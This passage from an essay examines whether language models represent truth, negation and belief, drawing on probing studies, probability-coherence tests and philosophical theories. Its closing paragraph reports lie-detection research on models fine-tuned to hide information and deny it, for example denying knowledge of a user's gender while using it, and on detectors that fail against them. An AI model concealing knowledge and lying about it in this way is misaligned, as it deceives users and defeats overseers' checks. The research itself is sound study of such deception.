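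But the controls were the only coherent statements, so the probe could have learned to distinguish ordinary sentences from the kind found in philosophy books. Lee acknowledges this confound and thinks the near-chance results for words and letter sequences reduce it but do not remove it. The other group was also not limited to contradictions. Its 68 statements consisted of 24 contradictions, 32 paradoxes, and 12 puzzles that contain no contradiction, such as the ship whose planks are all replaced. The prompt also asked for a classification, and Lee recorded the activations just before the answer, so the probe might partly be detecting the answer the model was about to give. A fairer test would use odd but coherent controls and ordinary contradictions, such as "The shop is open and it is not open".

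Even a perfect result from Lee's probe would not reveal contradictions in what a model represents. The probe tests for recognition that a statement is contradictory. A person who recognizes the problem in "The shop is open and it is not open" has represented a contradiction without holding contradictory beliefs. An inspector wants to find cases where a model represents two incompatible things and its activations contain no sign of the conflict.

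### Probabilities that should add up

Tests of outputs are more advanced, because researchers can simply ask a model for its probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability:

*P*(*X*) = sum over *z* of *P*(*z*) × *P*(*X* | *z*)

Suppose a source that may be careful or careless reports a claim. A model might assign a probability of 0.7 to the source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to the claim if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its probability for the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If it answers 0.70 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to match another, and measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*). Here the gap is about 0.42.

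The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points in both cases. It was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting incoherence from variation between answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26. Most of GLM's gap came from variation between wordings, which averaging several answers would reduce. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, with a typical size of 0.28, compared with 0.11 for GLM.

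In every model, larger gaps between two estimates of the same quantity went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Some correlation is inevitable, because when two estimates are far apart, at least one must be wrong. For the same reason, the gap can be used to identify unreliable answers when nobody knows the right one. The models almost always passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one.

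In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) found that such checks are not trivial for every system. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" for each label. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode switched off. They obtained Qwen's probabilities both from its scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer and by asking it to write the probabilities down.

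| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 6.7% |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 0.736 | 41.7% |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 0.122 | 1.054 | 11.9% |

Judging by the first word of each answer, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The word "not" was apparently not the main cause, because Qwen was just as unlikely to accept the negation when the question named the other two labels instead of using "not".

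Potash's models could reason before answering, which may be why they passed the simple check so easily. But reasoning doesn't fully explain coherence, because Potash found no link between how long a model reasoned and how small its gap was, either across models or within a single model.

### Incoherent answers and incoherent representations

The two rows for Qwen use the same weights and questions, but the sums are too low in one and slightly too high in the other. At most one of these errors can reflect the actual incoherence of the model's credences, and possibly neither does. The first-word scores could reflect a general preference for beginning an answer with "no", and the written probabilities could reflect which numbers people tend to write. Incoherent answers are therefore weak evidence of incoherent representations.

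Coherent answers are weak evidence of coherent representations. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model secretly picks something and answers questions about it. After the model has said that the thing is a mammal and a pet, its choice might drift from a dog to a cat. Both answers are true of both animals, so the conversation contains no contradiction, even though the model's representation has changed.

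It isn't obvious what a contradiction between representations would be. When a researcher scores "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" along a truth direction, the model has usually processed the two statements in separate runs, so the two activations never exist at the same time. High scores for both would show that the model is disposed to mark each statement as true when processing it. These dispositions resemble the separate belief states that Stalnaker attributes to people with contradictory beliefs.

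The weights are a more likely place for a lasting conflict. The reversal curse suggests that models store "A's mother is B" and "B's son is A" as separate entries, so training or editing could change one without changing the other. The model would then name B as A's mother and someone else as B's only son. An inspector who found two such entries would also have to show that the model uses both. The conflict would be real if changing one activation altered the model's answer about the mother and changing another altered its answer about the son. Otherwise, one of the entries might be an unused remnant.

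### Whether coherence norms apply

Finding a conflict would not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a system that is *irrational*, because it violates norms of rationality, from one that is *arational*, as a toaster is, because the norms don't apply to it. They grant for the sake of argument that language models represent the world, and conclude that base models are generally arational. A base model's task is to model its training text, which contradicts itself, so a model with a credence above 0.5 in both *p* and not-*p* might be doing its task perfectly.

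They propose to read credences from how likely the model is to assent when asked whether *p* is the case:

credence in *p* = *P*(assent) / (*P*(assent) + *P*(dissent))

The definition allows the credences in *p* and not-*p* to sum to something other than one, so that a model can fail to meet the standard of coherence.

Contradictory text doesn't lead to incoherent credences as easily as the argument implies. Suppose that 60 percent of writers believe *p*, the rest believe not-*p*, and each writer is consistent. A model that predicts a random writer's answer should give "yes" a probability of 0.6 when asked whether *p* and 0.4 when asked whether not-*p*. These add up to one, because an average of coherent credences is always coherent. For the credences to be incoherent, either individual writers must be inconsistent or the text must contain some other asymmetry, such as people being more likely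 to raise a question when they expect the answer "yes".

Hofweber and colleagues think that coherence norms do apply to models that developers have trained further to be truthful. Their argument relies on a result by the philosopher James Joyce about credences scored by their squared distance from the truth, where true counts as 1, false counts as 0, and a lower score is better.

| Credence in *p* | Credence in not-*p* | Score if *p* is true | Score if *p* is false |
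|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.890 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The coherent credences in the second row are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every case, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

It is less certain whether post-training gives a model this aim. Hofweber and colleagues mention the objection that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. The earlier training also makes failures hard to interpret, since an incoherent answer could be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of the training text. To distinguish the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control. They report that in their early experiments of this kind, the model's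 probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was.

A system can have propositions and still be inconsistent or make errors in reasoning, as people do. People's probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities typically add up to more than one, and so do Jev's for the three labels, with an average total of 1.14. Conflict doesn't show that a system has propositions either, since two thermometers in one room can read 19 and 21 degrees without either representing anything as false.

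A better test is whether a model treats *p* and not-*p* as opposed when it learns something new. Suppose a model's credences in them are 0.8 and 0.5, and evidence for *p* moves them to 0.9 and 0.4. Their sum still exceeds one by 0.3, but the model has treated evidence for *p* as evidence against not-*p*. Another model might start at a coherent 0.5 and 0.5 and move to 0.9 and 0.5. Checking the credences before the evidence arrived would reveal a fault only in the first model, although the second is the one that doesn't treat *p* and not-*p* as opposed.

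## When a represented truth value counts as belief or understanding

Saying that a model has credences assumes that it believes things to some degree, and probabilities for *p* and not-*p* that sum to one don't show that it does. A spreadsheet can keep two numbers summing to one by lowering one whenever someone raises the other, but it has no beliefs. A model that treated *p* and not-*p* as opposed in every test might be doing no more than this.

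Someone who says that a model "has" the proposition that Paris is in France could be making any of three claims:

- *Content*: some state inside the model represents Paris as being in France.
- *Acceptance*: the model takes this to be true.
- *Understanding*: the model grasps what it is for Paris to be in France, including what this rules out.

People can represent, believe or understand a claim without doing all three. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that Paris is in Spain represents that claim without accepting it. A juror can understand a charge without believing it, and a pupil who barely understands an equation can accept it on a teacher's word. In a language model, a high score along a truth direction might mean that the model accepts a statement, or that it represents most writers, or a character in the prompt, as accepting the statement.

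A model's assertions don't settle whether it accepts anything either. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves can be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. Nearly all the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Acceptance rose by 40 percentage points if the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, or by 53 when the models reasoned first. So the models distinguish saying something from presenting oneself as believing it.

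Zheng and colleagues then asked the models what they could say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately which states a speaker might be in after saying each thing. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. The models' written reasoning relied on a remembered rule, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 percent of cases. Knowing the rule that connects assertion with belief does not guarantee that a model's own assertions express beliefs.

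### Whether a text predictor can believe anything

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument, made by some critics, that language models believe nothing because developers train them only to predict text. They quote Murray Shanahan's remark that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, since "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", and reply that a system's goal doesn't determine the means it uses to reach that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things. A model may likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a physics textbook, whose next words are easier to predict with some grasp of physics. Chalmers adds that post-training usually rewards true answers directly, though imperfectly.

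The reply defeats the objection as stated, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs. Evolution also produced sunflowers, which turn towards the sun without having beliefs about it. Whether training has led models to track truth is an empirical question, and the truth directions in recent models are the best evidence that it has.

A different objection is that a model trained only on text can't connect words to what they describe. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages it carries. When an islander describes a new invention, a catapult, the octopus can't connect the description with anything, because it has never seen the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats are among the causes of text about cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to a model's activations. They add that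 a sufficiently capable reader could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, and that some models process images as well as text.

Whether or not these replies succeed, the objection is stronger for "Paris" than for "not", because "not" doesn't stand for an object that the octopus would need to see. Its meaning shows in how sentences relate to each other, and text contains plenty of evidence about that. If a model mishandles negation, its lack of senses is probably not the reason.

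The philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone who has a belief ought to change it in response to strong counter-evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. It follows that a state that evidence can't change is not a belief. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed whatever users tell it, which seems to rule out beliefs stored there. But models respond to evidence in the prompt, so Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's activations could contain beliefs that last for one conversation. On that view, a model has no belief about Paris between conversations, and Chalmers's comparison between a model's weights and what people believe while asleep would fail.

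### Rival accounts of belief

For representationalists, a system believes that Paris is in France if it has an internal state that represents this and helps produce its behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The internal states must carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, which for language models is training rather than evolution. Their evidence for shared structure includes an experiment on GPT-3, a text-only model. After seeing numerical codes matched with the names of reds, it could match codes with the names of blues, as if it already represented how colours are related.

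A map can represent colours, places and squares on an Othello board, but you can't use a map to deny one thing while leaving the rest open. So this evidence supports the claim that models have content in a broad sense better than the claim that they have content they can negate.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for representation is strong but leave open whether models have beliefs. A belief has to guide behaviour stably, and small changes in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They consider two defences of the claim that models have beliefs. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might pursue one stable goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, and lie when it gives inconsistent answers. The first defence doesn't help when a model changes its verdict between two wordings in a single conversation. The second needs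 independent evidence of the goal, since otherwise it could explain away any answer.

Interpretationists don't require any particular internal state for belief. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines believing something, roughly, as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Beliefs and desires therefore go together, and a system that labelled statements correctly but had no goals would believe nothing. A person who could act only by writing messages could still have beliefs, which answers the objection that language models can't act because they only produce text.

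Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game as evidence that models have plans. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. They call such evidence suggestive, and it is thin. Interpreters now have much more evidence, because developers use models as agents that carry out long tasks. For example, an agent booking a trip to Lyon might read that the nine o'clock train does not stop there. If it then chooses another train, without being asked to judge any statement, an interpretationist has some reason to credit it with the belief that the nine o'clock train does not stop there.

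Inferentialists accept conceptual role semantics, on which a state's content comes from its inferences. Chalmers groups this view with others that appeal to *use*, or what a state brings about, and contrasts them with views that appeal to *information*, or what a state correlates with. Information works well for perception, since a neuron that fires in the presence of edges plausibly represents edges. It works less well for abstract concepts such as addition, while use often leaves content indeterminate, so many theories now combine the two. Negation surely requires an appeal to use, since nothing in a scene correlates with "not" the way an edge correlates with a neuron's firing.

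For an inferentialist, content and understanding are nearly the same, because a state has the content only if it supports the right inferences. Acceptance is still separate, since people also draw inferences from claims they suppose but don't accept. Decoding "true" from an activation with a probe would establish neither content nor acceptance, because it shows what the activation correlates with, not how the model uses it.

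These theories differ on how to describe a model whose activations mark negated statements correctly but whose answers get them wrong. A representationalist could say that the model has the right representation, but would want to know what else that representation does. An interpretationist who considers only behaviour would not attribute the correct belief to the model. An inferentialist might doubt that the activations mean what the probe's labels suggest.

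### Four criteria for belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a standard for such cases. Economists can measure how strongly people believe something by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings, and money may not motivate it. Researchers can, however, record and alter everything that happens inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false and use the tag to produce its output. They set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

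| Criterion | What it requires | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded values are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Bürger and colleagues' classifier was right for about 94 percent of simple statements on new topics |
| Coherence | The values respect logic and probability, survive rewording and extend to combinations of statements | The same classifier was right for 75 percent of statements joined by "and" or "or", and Haller and colleagues found that translation made truth probes less accurate |
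| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across different subjects | Truth directions carried over between simple topics, but Poulis and colleagues found a different direction for statements that require counting |
| Use | The model relies on the values, in the way one relies on beliefs, to produce its output | Marks and Tegmark changed models' true-or-false verdicts by adding a truth direction |

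The case for requiring *accuracy* is that true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, because someone could deliberately train a model on falsehoods. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. However, researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online. Researchers found one such coincidence by testing negated statements. Adding these statements to a dataset is easy, but removing the other coincidences will be harder.

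*Coherence* can be tested without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model shouldn't represent both that claim and its negation as true. It should also assign the same truth value to sentences that describe the same situation, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". But coherence can't identify belief by itself, as the failures of contrast-consistent search showed.

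*Uniformity* is the most debatable of the four criteria. A model that marked truth along one direction for cities and along the reverse direction for animals would fail it, even if the model never made a mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a model might track truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense. They require uniformity because researchers have little use for a representation they can't find in new domains. They also allow that better methods could reveal a uniform pattern where simple probes find none. For instance, statements joined by "and" might get their truth values in later layers than simple statements do. A failure of uniformity is therefore better evidence that a probe is limited than that the model lacks beliefs.

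*Use* connects the other criteria with behaviour, and it is the hardest to test. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed what models said when asked for a verdict, but a belief should also affect decisions in which nobody mentions truth. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an intervention made the model represent "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend the newspaper. Wrong answers don't by themselves show that a model isn't using what it represents, because a liar relies on true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does.

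The four criteria leave open whether beliefs must change sensibly over time, so a model could meet all four at every moment and still not lower its credence in not-*p* when it learns that *p*.

### Answers that ignore what probes can read

Some base models come close to the case on which the theories disagree. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions. The main test of negation used 748 pairs of statements, such as the true "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and the false "The city of Bokaro is not in India". Each model had to answer "True" or "False", and its score for a statement was the log-odds of "True" over "False", averaged over both orders of the two options. Probes for truth read the activation at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers.

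Laubrock reports both the probes and the answers as *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well a judge separates two classes:

*d′* = √2 × *z*(AUC)

AUC is again the chance that a true statement outscores a false one, and *z* converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. Since *z*(0.5) is 0, guessing gives a *d′* of 0, and ranking false statements above true ones gives a negative *d′*. A *d′* of 0.80 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, and −0.88 to about 0.27. With 748 pairs, the highest possible *d′* is 4.54.

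Unlike accuracy, *d′* is not affected by a general preference for one answer. Suppose a model scores true statements at −2 and false ones at −3. It answers "False" every time and is right half the time, but moving its threshold to −2.5 would make every answer correct. If the scores were reversed, moving the threshold would not correct their order.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
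|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly in all six base models. But Apertus ranked the statements backwards, OLMo 2 barely separated them, and both answered "False" almost every time. The two Gemma base models are harder to assess because they assigned at most about a quarter of their probability to "True" and "False" combined. In Apertus and OLMo 2, the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, was enough to correct the answers.

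Laubrock borrows a distinction from research on human memory and calls the information in the Apertus base model available but not accessible. Information that plays no part in producing the answer fails Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, at least for this question, so on their criteria it isn't enough to say that the model knew which statements were true and didn't say so. The backwards ranking also doesn't show that the model was lying. A probe trained on affirmative statements ranked the negated ones backwards too, with a *d′* of −1.43 in Apertus and −1.28 in OLMo 2. The simplest explanation is that the models' answers followed whether the city and the country belong together, as that probe largely did, although Laubrock didn't check this statement by statement.

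The perfect scores also have the same weakness as Haller and colleagues' results on negation. Laubrock trained and tested the probes only on negated statements, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting that Bokaro goes with India and reversing the label. The scores prove only that the fact was available at the last position, although *Represented but misread* treats them as proof that the combination of fact and negation was available there. Other researchers have found a general truth direction, so a single probe could plausibly classify both affirmative and negated statements in these models, but someone would have to test this in the base models that answered badly.

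If the base models represented the fact but not the combination, they failed to work out the answer rather than to report it. To find where fine-tuning corrected this, Laubrock moved activations from each fine-tuned model into its base model while both processed the same prompt. In OLMo 2, moving only the activations at the statement itself, at layer 12, produced 82 percent of the improvement. The later layers of the base model could evidently use the new representation, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the change didn't depend on the task being given first.

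In Apertus, the same exchange produced at most 23 percent of the improvement, while moving the activations at the words after the statement produced 96 percent at layer 10. The description "it knows but does not say" therefore fits Apertus better than OLMo 2. However, Apertus might still combine the fact with the "not" at those later words, in which case the base model was failing to compute the truth value there.

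Post-training doesn't generally make a model's answers match its representations. Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes could tell the texts apart, but post-training lowered the *d′* of the answers by 0.34 on average. A search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and a sample of Apertus's found many requests to judge statements as true or false but none to judge who wrote a text. Fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts raised its *d′* to 2.18 on newspaper articles from another source. The fine-tuned model's *d′* on students' chat messages was −0.58, although a probe could still detect their authorship with a *d′* of 1.32.

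People who believe something can usually report it when asked, whatever the subject. These models seem to depend much more on training with the particular kind of question, which makes it harder to count what a probe finds as a belief. All of the models are small, and larger ones may depend less on such training.

### Recording attitudes as well as contents

Chalmers argues that even if better probes could list every proposition a model represents, the list would leave out the system's attitude to each one, which is essential. A *propositional attitude* is a relation in which a system stands to a proposition, such as believing, intending, fearing or supposing it. For example, a system might represent the same proposition, that members of some group are often denied loans, because it believes that this happens or because it has this as a goal. Chalmers's *propositional interpretability* aims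 to explain a system in terms of both its attitudes and their contents.

In his chess example of thought logging, the program judges that a certain move will win, adopts that move as a goal, and makes it. Without the labels "goal" and "judge", a reader couldn't tell from the log whether the program wanted to make the move or only expected to. An ideal log would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. A truth direction could supply at most the judgements, and it might not even do that, because a model reading "Suppose that Paris is in Spain" has to represent a claim that it shouldn't accept.

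Chalmers expects the project to take decades. One obstacle is that the list might never end, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p* or *q*, for every *q*. A log could avoid this by recording only active judgements or by answering specific queries. Another obstacle is that philosophers have no complete theory of what gives a state its content. On the most popular theories, content also depends on a system's surroundings, so a record of the system's activations might not be enough.

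Current methods each fall short in their own way:

- *Probes* usually need people to choose the propositions in advance and to know which are true. They also detect something like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.
- *Causal tracing* uses patching to find where a model stores a fact, one fact at a time. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it could advise flying to Rome to see the tower, but the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't bring up the Eiffel Tower.
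- *Sparse autoencoders* produce a list that nobody has to specify in advance. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, had 34 million features. Most of the interpretable ones correspond to concepts such as Rwanda, with nothing to show how the concepts combine. Some may not even be concepts. A feature that is active when the model flatters someone doesn't show that the model is representing flattery.
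- *Chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, are already in sentences and can include goals and probabilities. But they leave things out and sometimes misstate why the model gave its answer.

Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no minds, and so no attitudes, by saying that interpretability can use a less demanding notion of attitude. In this generalised sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. This lets researchers begin without settling whether models have minds, but it also means that an entry in a log of generalised attitudes could record content and a kind of acceptance in a system that understands nothing. A thermostat, for example, can register 60 degrees or 70, which are contraries, but it cannot represent merely that the temperature is not 70.

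Lie detection is a practical test of reading belief from activations, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared two activation probes, a classifier that uses the probabilities of a model's replies, and a judge that reads the model's chain of thought. When prompts told models to lie, the first three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. They did much worse on 13 models that had been fine-tuned to hide something, such as one that used feminine forms when translating a user's message into French but denied having any information about the user's gender. On these models the better probe scored 0.65 and the other two detectors 0.52 and 0.50, where guessing scores 0.5. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in language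 models trained to judge transcripts. Their AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Cooney and colleagues' chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on their 13 fine-tuned models, but they had also used the chain of thought to verify what those models believed, which gave the judge an advantage. Testing a lie detector requires a separate way to establish what the model believes, and no such method for language models is yet beyond dispute.
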